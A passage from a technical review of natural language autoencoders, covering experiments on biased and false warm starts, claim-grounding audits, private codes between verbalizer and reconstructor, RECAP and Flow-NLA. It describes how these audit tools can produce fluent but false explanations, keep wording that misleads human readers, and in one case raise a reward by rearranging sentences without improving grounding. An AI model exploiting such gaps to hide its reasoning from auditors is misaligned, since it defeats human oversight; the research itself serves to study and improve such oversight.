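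Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's released code and settings, but with 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000. Claude wrote two or three short features for each passage, the last of which had to describe how the passage ended. After the warm start, reconstruction training ran for 780 iterations, with explanations limited to 150 tokens. A control NLA with ordinary explanations reached an FVE of 0.70. Zhang and Turner attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 0.75 to their smaller dataset, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports that the released NLA scored 0.752 on its own training data, half of which was chat.

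### Two tests with Carthage

In the simplest test, every warm-start explanation ended with the same sentence, a call to destroy Carthage. Zhang and Turner chose this opinion because Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold it. If they had used a religious or political opinion, someone could have objected that Qwen really did lean toward it.

After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations, but reconstruction training soon eliminated it. The sentence takes up about 11 of the 150 tokens, leaving less room for text that helps reconstruction. With unlimited space, dropping it would not reduce the squared error.

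Suppose the verbalizer writes two explanations of an activation from a bread recipe. One ends with a sentence about Carthage, and the other replaces it with a sentence of the same length saying that the text has just listed the flour. If this change lowers the squared error from 0.32 to 0.30 (invented numbers), training makes the sentence about flour more probable and the one about Carthage less probable. Similar comparisons recur for activations of every kind, so the effect builds up quickly.

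Zhang and Turner then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into each feature so that it would be hard to remove. For example, Claude compared the momentum of an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 iterations of reconstruction training and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 explanations in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with praise, and one was about Carthage College. The metaphors, unlike the fixed sentence, had some connection to the passages, but a plain description gives the reconstructor the same information in fewer tokens.

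The length limit removes useless text only when something more useful could take its place. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, a developer subtracted a tiny amount from the reward for every token. Explanations became 28% shorter, and the FVE didn't fall. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, though the developer couldn't tell how much. Still, ordinary NLA explanations seem to contain a good deal of text that doesn't help reconstruction.

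The Carthage tests are also easier than the case that matters most for audits. Claude praised Carthage whatever the passage was about, so the praise carried no information. If Claude instead tended to guess "the model suspects a test" whenever a passage looked like an exam, the reconstructor could use the phrase to infer that the passage looked like an exam. Training would then favor keeping the phrase whether or not the target model suspected anything. Zhang and Turner didn't test this kind of bias, but their explanation of the Carthage results implies that it could survive training.

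### The false warm start

For the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of a passage and then write something related to them but completely false. The prompt included the instruction "EVERY STATEMENT MUST BE FALSE!" One passage advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop had listed exactly four required materials. It also invented a role for the last word in an account of Japanese pottery, but quoted the word correctly.

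Claude almost always got the last words right despite the instruction, and sometimes failed to follow it in other ways. For a passage about a library catalogue of Beethoven subjects, the first paragraph of its "false" explanation was about half right.

The false explanations were harder for the reconstructor to use. After the warm start, its FVE was 0.33 on Claude's false explanations, compared with 0.61 for the control's reconstructor on ordinary ones. The verbalizer, however, learned to imitate false explanations almost as well as ordinary ones (a loss of 1.43 compared with 1.39), and Zhang and Turner don't know why. By the end of reconstruction training, the NLA that started from false explanations had an FVE of 0.68, nearly as high as the control's.

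To find out whether it had also become more truthful, Zhang and Turner ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims, roughly one or two per sentence, and scored each claim from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true). Its instructions were to be lenient with partial credit, give nonsense a 0 and skip any claim it couldn't check.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
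|---|---|---|
| Supported claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Supported claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The gap in supported claims narrowed from about 21 percentage points to 7, but almost entirely because the control got worse. If reconstruction strongly favoured true claims, both NLAs should have improved.

One test passage was about following a set on an exercise machine with "Manual Resistance", and ended partway through the word "exercise", at "exer". The control's explanation described it as "exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing" and included a long quotation that wasn't in the passage. The explanation from the NLA with the false start described it as "a book on exercise book design" and also included a made-up quotation. Both stayed roughly on the subject and correctly gave "exer" as the final fragment. One of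 the researchers and Claude both preferred the control's explanation, but a reader relying on either one would learn little beyond the general subject.

The figure of 0.7% may understate how accurate the second NLA's explanations were. They often included the correct last word, and a lenient judge should have given them some credit for that. Perhaps the judge marked a whole claim false if the claim combined a correct quotation with a wrong account of what came next. Zhang and Turner don't specify how they turned scores between 0 and 1 into a percentage of supported claims. If they counted only claims with high scores, partial credit wouldn't appear in the result. Neither possibility would remove the difference between the two NLAs, since the same judge scored both.

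### How false explanations could still work

Zhang and Turner suggest that the few true parts of an explanation may be enough for good reconstruction. An activation at the end of a passage depends heavily on the last few words, and Claude quoted these correctly even when it was supposed to lie. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of an NLA explanation severely damaged the reconstruction, while deleting the other two had little effect.

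An NLA trained with only the final paragraph of each ordinary warm-start explanation reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 iterations. The verbalizer could have learned to put other information into that paragraph during training, so the result doesn't prove that the last words accounted for the whole score. But it shows that an NLA can score almost as well as the control without starting from the paragraphs that describe the subject and genre.

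The developer who penalized length saw a similar tendency. Under the highest penalty, the verbalizer usually wrote just the last few words of the source or its final token, and occasionally nothing. These outputs add little for readers who already have the source text.

The false claims may also have carried information. Claude had to write something related to the real features, so the reconstructor can still tell from an invented history of arpilleras that the passage is about a textile craft with a regional tradition. If Claude tends to invent similar falsehoods for similar texts, the reconstructor can learn the pattern. In the earlier example of a training step, "whippet" worked the same way for a passage about greyhounds.

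The experiment therefore tests a milder case than the one in the recoding argument. Claude's false explanations were mostly near misses with correct last words, rather than systematic exchanges of words, such as "bread" for dogs. The results are good evidence that an NLA can reconstruct well while getting nearly every detail wrong, but they don't show whether it would keep a systematic exchange. Zhang and Turner could test that by applying a fixed exchange of words to the ordinary explanations, including the words that describe the ending, before the warm start.

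The KL penalty may be another reason why the falsehoods persisted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalize the verbalizer for moving away from its state just after the warm start. If the warm start trained it to write falsehoods, a verbalizer that began to write true claims would lose reward for departing from that state. Zhang and Turner don't discuss the penalty, but their runs probably included it, since they started from the released settings and report only one significant change, the number of documents.

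The first Carthage test suggests that the penalty, if it was active, wasn't strong enough to preserve everything. Suppose the reference model assigned a 1% probability to ending an explanation without the sentence about Carthage. Leaving the sentence out would then add log(100), or about 4.6, to the verbalizer's KL estimate (before multiplying by β). Training still removed the sentence quickly. But correcting a false explanation means changing most of its claims, which would probably increase the penalty more than dropping one sentence. It might also improve reconstruction less, because by then the reconstructor has learned to use the false claims. A run from the false start with the penalty turned off would show how much of the falsehood was due to the penalty.

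Zhang and Turner acknowledge that Qwen2.5-7B is small and rather dated, and that their dataset was small. Their control was also much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, for which a different judge found that the source supported 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a larger model would have more to gain from correcting a false start or would be better at using false text.

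### A warm start on quotations

A reader of the study asked what would happen if the warm start used the closing words of each passage instead of Claude's guesses. In a quick experiment described in the reply, the verbalizer was first trained to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the source, which it did badly. After this warm start, the full round trip had an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new baseline. Reconstruction training then raised it to 0.67, about what the new baseline reached.

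The finished NLA wrote loose imitations of its source. For a passage about paleo diet recipes, it produced text in the style of a paleo cookbook that broke off at "macaron", as the source did. For a speech from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote an old-fashioned discourse on friendship, which matched the speech's tone but not its subject.

| Texts used for the warm start | Reconstructor's FVE on those texts | FVE of the finished NLA |
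|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary explanations | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Claude's false explanations | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Final paragraph of the ordinary explanations | Not reported | 0.67 |
| Last 64 tokens of the source | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The differences in the last column are probably too small to interpret, because the new baseline apparently scored about 0.03 lower than the original control, which is more than the difference between the true and false starts. The first column isn't comparable with the last, because it measures how well the reconstructor did with the warm-start texts themselves, not with the verbalizer's attempts to write them.

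### Does using English push a system toward explaining itself?

An NLA might write English because it started out writing English, because English is the easiest code to use with a reconstructor that already reads it, or because the loss rewards English. These explanations imply different results from a different warm start or much longer training.

There is strong evidence that NLAs tend to keep the writing habits they start with. An NLA that began with false claims went on making them, and one that began by quoting produced imitations of its source. In Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The Carthage tests show that training can quickly break a habit when other text would make better use of the space, but the habit seems to last when the alternative would improve reconstruction only slightly. None of these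 experiments separates the effect of the KL penalty from the tendency of small training steps to keep a model near its starting point.

English is probably also easy for the reconstructor to use, because the reconstructor starts as a shortened copy of the target model. Reading the source text should put it in a state much like the one it has to predict, which may be why it scored 0.81 on exact quotations after the warm start alone. Both halves would have to learn a completely new code together, whereas ordinary English works from the beginning.

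But the reconstructor in the garbled runs had also begun as a copy of a language model, and its ability to read English didn't prevent the garbling. Training also changes how a reconstructor reads text. The one started from false explanations learned to get useful information from untrue statements, much as the German translator in the language-drift experiment learned to interpret "punk" as "child".

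Even if English is the easiest code for the autoencoder to use, the English it produces is not necessarily an explanation. *Why wouldn't the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating the context?* argues that the ideal text for rebuilding an activation is the input that produced it, if both halves of the autoencoder are about as capable as the target model. The score of 0.81 fits this argument. If English is easiest because the reconstructor can process it as the target model would, this favours repeating the input over describing what the target model is doing with it.

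The experiments do not support the idea that the loss itself rewards English. If the warm start had trained the verbalizer to write in a cipher, the KL penalty would help preserve the cipher. As Šekrst and Geld argue, the reconstructor only needs text that identifies the activation, and a sentence can do this while misdescribing what the activation does. The NLA started from false explanations is nearly an example of this.

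Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the best case that reconstruction encourages some openness. Training rewards the verbalizer for capturing the activation comprehensively, so it might honestly report something that the target model would lie about if asked. This seems right but incomplete. The squared error favours including information that affects the activation, even if the target model would prefer to hide it. But the verbalizer can pass that information to the reconstructor in wording that misleads a person. And reporting a suspicion or an intention brings little reward if it accounts for only a small part of the activation, however important it is to an auditor.

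The experiment with quotations tests self-explanation most directly. The code was still English and the objective was still reconstruction, but the text no longer described anything. Chalnev's NLA, whose warm start included predicting the surrounding words, also mostly produced guesses about the source. Anthropic's NLAs appear to describe a model's "thinking" largely because their warm-start examples did.

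Developers can reward true claims separately from reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model judge gave the verbalizer extra reward for verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones during the last 50 iterations of training. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, and the only meaningful loss on the other tests was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations. Using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. Because the judge could only verify claims against the text, this training does not directly check claims about the model's own reasoning.

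## Testing single claims against the reconstruction

A judge with access to the source text can tell whether the text supports a claim, but not whether the claim contributed to the reconstruction. A made-up name might help the reconstructor a lot or make no difference. In July 2026, Hiskias Dingeto measured how much individual claims contribute in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

### Changing one claim at a time

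Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted claims from explanations to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative instead, which leaves the rest of the explanation and its length almost the same. The test uses a score based on the cosine between the reconstruction and the real activation:

score = (cosine − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to, so a score of 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The effect of a claim is

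drop = score of the original explanation − score after changing the claim

A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. As an invented example, suppose an explanation describes a greyhound race in Dublin, with a cosine of 0.85 and a floor of 0.05. Its score is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84. Changing "greyhound" to "horse" reduces the cosine to 0.78 and the score to 0.77, a drop of 0.07. Changing "Dublin" to "Cardiff" reduces the cosine only to 0.84, and the score drops by 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the claim about greyhounds is grounded and the claim about Dublin isn't, whether or not the race took place there.

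Dingeto applied the test to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using explanations of ordinary web text. The explanations scored 0.84, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10.

The result depends on keeping the edits small. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote nearby text, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The audit therefore used a different model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

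Many of the claims Dingeto edited were probably false to begin with. In a related test, about 75% of the NLA's claims were false, and choosing the most truthful of five explanations reduced this only to 69%. Lek and colleagues similarly found that more than three quarters of the claims in each of four released NLAs had no support in the source. Many of Dingeto's edits must therefore have replaced one false detail with another, and there is little reason to expect that to worsen the reconstruction. The low figure is partly due to confabulation, but it still means that a good score is almost no evidence that a particular detail is right.

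### Why 2% is a lower bound

The reconstruction score isn't very sensitive to individual claims, even when the activation contains the relevant information. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by the resulting score. The ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. The two tests are too different for this to be a proper correction, but it suggests how far off the 2.1% might be.

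Dingeto's comparison of general topics with specific facts avoids this problem because it uses linear probes, rather than the NLA, to read both directly from single activations. After correcting for guessing, the probes recovered about 18% of the general topics but only 6% of the specific facts. Averaging activations over many positions raised the figure for topics to about 50%. So the verbalizer seems to get details wrong largely because the activation doesn't contain them, at least in a form a linear probe can read.

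Reading a later layer would help only a little. For 316 false claims, Dingeto applied the model's own output layer to the activation and checked whether the correct word was among the 50 highest-ranked words. It was for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% near the end of the model.

Dingeto also altered whole explanations:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
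| Paraphrasing | 0.75 |
| Masking words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffling the words | 0.32 |
| Masking the content words | 0.04 |

Exact wording mattered fairly little, as in Anthropic's paraphrase test. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text. This is probably right, but masking the content words removes both the gist and the details, so the last row can't separate their effects. Many details could also each contribute too little for the claim test to detect.

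Denamganaï found a similar gap by testing what a reader could learn from the explanations. A language model read an explanation of a Qwen activation and had to pick the true account of the conversation from a list that usually also contained eight false ones. When the false accounts described other conversations, the model scored 0.86, where chance is 0.5. When they were copies of the true account with one or two details changed, it scored 0.615. On this harder test, it scored 0.563 even with an explanation from a different conversation, so the right explanation added little. The model was almost always right when it could see the conversation.

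### Private codes in stories with known facts

With web text, it is hard to tell whether a false detail is a code or a bad guess. Dingeto therefore built small artificial worlds in which every fact was known. In one, each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all chosen from short lists. A small language model learned to predict these stories. Dingeto then trained an NLA on activations taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

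In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", who then paints and finds a shell. This explanation scored 0.94.

| Claim | True? | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She paints | No | 0.14 |
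| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and barely on the true one. One of the three was about an activity the model hadn't read about yet, so the activation couldn't have contained it. Both halves of the NLA had apparently come to use "paint" to convey something else about the activation.

Dingeto found codes like these in all five runs of standard training. For the kinds of fact the codes affected, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

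To check whether the codes were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without this verbalizer's explanations. Where the codes occurred, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading. The overall score also fell, by between 0.17 and 0.38. The results were similar when the new reconstructor learned from descriptions with different sentence structures. Paraphrasing probably wouldn't have exposed these codes, because a paraphrase would still put Mia at a market.

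The codes developed even though the warm start used true descriptions of the stories. This probably happened because the descriptions covered the whole story, including the parts the model hadn't read. The verbalizer therefore learned to name an activity and an ending every time, even when it could only guess them. If its guesses varied with the activation in any regular way, the reconstructor could learn to use them, much as partners in a signalling game adapt to each other.

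Private codes develop more easily in the artificial setting than they would in a large NLA, because each fact had at most 20 possible words and the verbalizer did not start as a copy of the model it described. When Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between two released NLAs, only Gemma's showed signs of a private code, and its own reconstructor did better by just 12 percentage points. Private codes are therefore a risk of this kind of training, but they don't explain most of the false claims in the released NLAs.

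### Training the target model to be easier to read

Dingeto first tried to solve the problem by rewarding the Qwen verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the share of grounded claims in the audit didn't change. The verbalizer had learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences.

Another approach trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This made the activations less informative, because the reconstructions leave out much of what the activations contain, and moving the activations towards them removes that content. Even newly trained probes could no longer find it, although the model predicted text as well as before.

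The method that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model's training in a different way. Small linear classifiers read an activation and predict facts that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as the place in a story. The target model then minimizes

language-modelling loss + w × the classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. The target model is rewarded for keeping the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Because the classifiers' targets come from the text, the model can't satisfy them by making its activations emptier.

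In the artificial worlds, new probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, and the model's predictions got worse by only 0.001 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. For the story about Mia, the verbalizer now correctly named the forest and the compass, and changing either one lowered the score by about 0.3. It still invented an ending in which Mia found an acorn, but the reconstruction did not depend on it.

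The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen content was whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new probe detects the words (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of words named by the NLA that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
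| Share of words in the text that the NLA named | 7% | 29% |

More than half of the words the verbalizer named were still wrong. A probe that found the same share of the words in the text was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer failed to express information in the activation. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true words didn't close this gap. RECAP reduced the difference between the share of grounded words and the share of true ones from 42 percentage points to 33, but did not eliminate misleading wording.

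Using RECAP to keep 64 words readable had no clear effect on the model's predictions, but keeping 512 words readable worsened them by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the classifiers, though using them at every tenth step preserved most of it. A developer can't add RECAP to a finished model without training it further. The developer also has to decide in advance what should be readable, so RECAP is a poor substitute for an NLA when an auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

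Readable content in an activation may play no part in what the model does. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activation, the model's behaviour hardly changed. RECAP can help an auditor check what an activation contains, but not what the model uses that content for.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't settle what an activation is for, even if every claim about the text is true. They divide an explanation into parts that identify the activation, by distinguishing it from others, and parts that characterize it, by describing what it does. In the example about softening bad news, the mention of words like "sorry" identifies the activation, while the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news characterizes it.

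Another of their examples comes from earlier research at Anthropic, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The activation could be described as representing "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score, but only the first helps a reader understand how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that a real activation contains much more than Texas, so the two phrases would not score exactly the same.

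In Anthropic's deletion test, related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space rather than truth.

Šekrst and Geld also offer weaker interpretations of two of Anthropic's main results. The experiments on evaluation awareness showed that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But they argue that this state need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark could respond to the same changes.

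In the original experiments, only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations probably mentioned tests because the users did, which fits the weaker reading. But the rate was also low for real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around its safeguards, even though these can closely resemble safety tests. Formatting also can't explain the steering results, because the prompts stayed the same. However, the steering vector came from the difference between two prompts, so it could have represented more than the idea of being tested.

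In the other experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the explanation had captured a latent belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalized. The state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give certain outputs. The last seems the least likely, since the edit didn't add any number. The difference between the first two may not matter much to an auditor, because in either case the model would be using information about the reward.

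### What causal edits can answer

The edits to the rabbit and reward explanations are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. If changing a claim changes the model's behaviour in the way the new words imply, the words apparently describe something that influences that behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence, but point out that it comes from steering the model and observing its answers. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that picked out the same region but described it wrongly.

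The success of these edits is compatible with Dingeto's finding that few claims affect the reconstruction. Anthropic's team changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the explanation, while Dingeto changed one claim at a time. The team also rescaled the difference before adding it, so even an edit that barely moved the reconstruction could have produced a strong steering vector.

Such edits can be effective but may reveal little about the original explanation. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used an NLA for a small Qwen model that often interrupts its mathematical reasoning to check it. At 35 such points in one solution, Vitenko replaced the end of the explanation, which predicted what would come next, with a fixed prediction that the calculation would continue. Averaging the resulting differences gave a single steering vector. Adding this vector at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output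 by 45.8% on 1,319 school mathematics problems, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points.

The vector came from one solution but worked on many other problems, at points for which nobody had generated an explanation. This suggests that the reconstructor can turn English into useful directions, but not that any particular explanation was correct. Vitenko acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether the explanations were needed, because there was no comparison with generic text written by hand. The words also didn't always have the effect they described. A vector built from text that predicted doubt didn't make the model express more doubt, although reversing the original vector did.

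According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a successful intervention doesn't necessarily confirm an interpretation of the model's normal computation. An added vector may change the output by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

Šekrst and Geld propose testing individual characterizing claims by changing each claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the researcher would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. They also want developers to report identifying and characterizing claims separately, and to publish the error rate for claims that people can check.

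This is a sensible procedure, but it needs two more controls. First, the researcher should make the same edit to an explanation of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector works equally well, the effect comes from the words rather than from anything the original explanation revealed. Second, the researcher should remove the supposed content from the activation without replacing it. If the model was relying on a suspicion of being tested, removing it should change the model's behaviour.

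A claim about a hidden objective predicts behaviour, and researchers can test those predictions without knowing in advance whether the objective exists. Šekrst and Geld therefore go too far when they suggest that no independent check is available for the cases that matter most, such as hidden objectives. A good reconstruction can't replace these tests. To distinguish a belief about being tested from a representation of exam-like text, researchers would also need situations in which the two predict different behaviour, and Anthropic's experiments included few of these.

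Denamganaï tested whether NLA explanations reveal when a hint has changed a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and again without it, which showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect this influence in the activation just before the answer. The NLA explanations of that activation never mentioned the hint and gave readers little help in telling whether it had caused the answer. An explanation at an earlier token might have mentioned the hint, but an auditor who read only the explanation just before the answer would have missed the reason for that answer.

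## What longer training improves and what it damages

More training improves an NLA's reconstructions, but it may not make the explanations more informative, more accurate or easier to read. Lek and colleagues measured these three properties separately while retraining NLAs for three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They followed Anthropic's recipe for up to 1,600 updates on web text, but took the warm-start explanations from another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, instead of Claude.

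### Three judges

The team used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in three separate roles and gave it only the text that each role required.

- The utility judge sees an explanation and a multiple-choice question, but not the source. Some questions concern the source text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it contains a particular name. Others ask which of ten passages came next, or whether the target model answered the user, refused or asked for clarification.
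- The source-support judge sees both the explanation and the source. It splits the explanation into claims and labels each as supported, contradicted or unsupported, quoting the source as evidence for the first two labels. It skips predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation.
- The writing judge sees only the explanation. It counts unclear or unfinished sentences, statements that conflict with each other, and repetition or filler.

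### Who lent the book?

A reader could answer many of the utility questions from the general subject alone. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues paired similar source texts and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. They illustrate this with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question "Who lent the book?" The judge answers once with the text's own explanation and once with the explanation of the other text. The score, in nats, is

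separation = log(probability of the right answer with the matching explanation ÷ its probability with the other explanation)

If both explanations mention only that somebody lent a book, the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.5 with each, and the score is log 1, or 0. If the matching explanation instead raises the probability to 0.8 and the other lowers it to 0.3, the score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98.

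Across 658 pairs, the average separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start, depending on the model. It rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates. Training therefore taught the verbalizers to convey more than the topic.

Most of this rise came from the mismatched explanations, which pushed the judge further towards the wrong answer. This is partly because the judge starts at 0.5, so a matching explanation can add at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while there is no limit to what a misleading one can subtract. The benefit of the matching explanation alone rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, which is like raising the probability of the right answer from 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82.

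Denamganaï's test with slightly altered accounts of a conversation gave a worse result. Measured from the score with an explanation of a different conversation, the right explanation closed only 12% of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the transcript closed 92 to 100%. The results probably differ because Lek and colleagues found their pairs among existing texts, which can differ in many ways besides the one in the question, whereas Denamganaï's altered accounts differed from the true one only in the disputed details.

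### Better reconstruction, worse writing

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models did well on the utility questions while making mostly unsupported claims:

| Target model | Classification questions right | Next passage identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
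| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The retrained NLAs were similar, with 77.5% to 84.2% of classification questions answered correctly and 77.8% to 83.7% of claims unsupported or contradicted. Both results can hold because a false claim can still help a reader, as the invented names for Jonn Hart did.

Confabulation and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues divided each by its value after the warm start and averaged the two ratios to get a single index. The correlation between this index and FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

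These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the damage, since anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with FVE. The researchers leave open whether the two have to go together. The index also seems to reflect writing more than accuracy. Late in training, explanations had 0.71 to 1.00 more writing defects than at the start, so the number had probably doubled or nearly doubled. Confabulation rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level.

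### Why squared error depends only on an average

Lek and colleagues suspected that the reward was part of the problem. A short derivation shows that squared error ignores some of the information in an explanation.

1. The activation h and the prediction u both have length one, so the squared error between them is 2 − 2(h·u), where h·u is the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Several activations could have produced the same text. Averaging the error over all of them gives 2 − 2(μ·u), where μ is the mean of those activations.
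3. The best prediction points in the same direction as μ. This gives an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean.

The expected error therefore depends only on the mean of the activations compatible with the text. In the earlier example of an activation that points right, left, up or down, the text "horizontal" did not reduce the error because right and left cancel out, leaving a mean of zero. The text "right or up" rules out just as many possibilities, but the mean of the remaining two is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the error falls from 2 to 0.59.

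Activations rarely cancel out so neatly, and most true details will shift the mean at least a little. But the size of the reward depends on that shift, not on how much the detail helps a reader, so "whippet" could get a larger reward than "sports report" for a passage about a greyhound race.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues built Flow-NLA to reward texts like "horizontal". Its reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and learns to remove the noise. De-Diffusion's image generator did much the same with photographs.

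Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 moves it to (0.55, 0.5). Right and up now look about equally likely. Without any text, the best estimate is roughly (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error drops to about 0.01.

The verbalizer's reward adds up the denoising errors over a wide range of noise levels. The reconstructor doesn't need the text when there is hardly any noise, and when there is almost nothing but noise, the task reverts to predicting the mean. In practice, about 96% of the variation in reward between explanations of the same activation came from the levels in between. Over the whole range, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 nats (one bit) higher than for an uninformative text, which matches the amount of information it gives.

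The verbalizer's warm start, GRPO and the KL penalty stayed the same. Each table entry gives the result for a standard NLA and then for Flow-NLA.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims unsupported or contradicted | 83.7% → 71.9% | 77.8% → 60.8% | 81.3% → 72.8% |
| Writing defects per explanation | 1.63 → 0.99 | 1.38 → 0.89 | 1.50 → 0.75 |
| Classification questions right | 79.7% → 80.3% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |
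| Score for predicting the model's type of response (0–100) | 74.9 → 72.9 | 82.4 → 84.8 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, and its confabulation rate stayed near or below its level after the warm start. But well over half of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

It isn't obvious why the new reward should reduce confabulation. It credits more of the information in a text, but it still measures how well the text predicts the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording. They also switched to scoring explanations with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor instead of its latest version, which might have steadied training by itself. They caution that other differences between the runs also make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

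Flow-NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor still adapt to each other. Over the first 200 updates on Qwen, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on explanations written at update 200, but by only 5.7 on explanations from the warm start. A frozen reconstructor also scored the newer explanations higher, so the verbalizer's progress did not depend entirely on this adaptation.

### Training curves on Qwen3-8B

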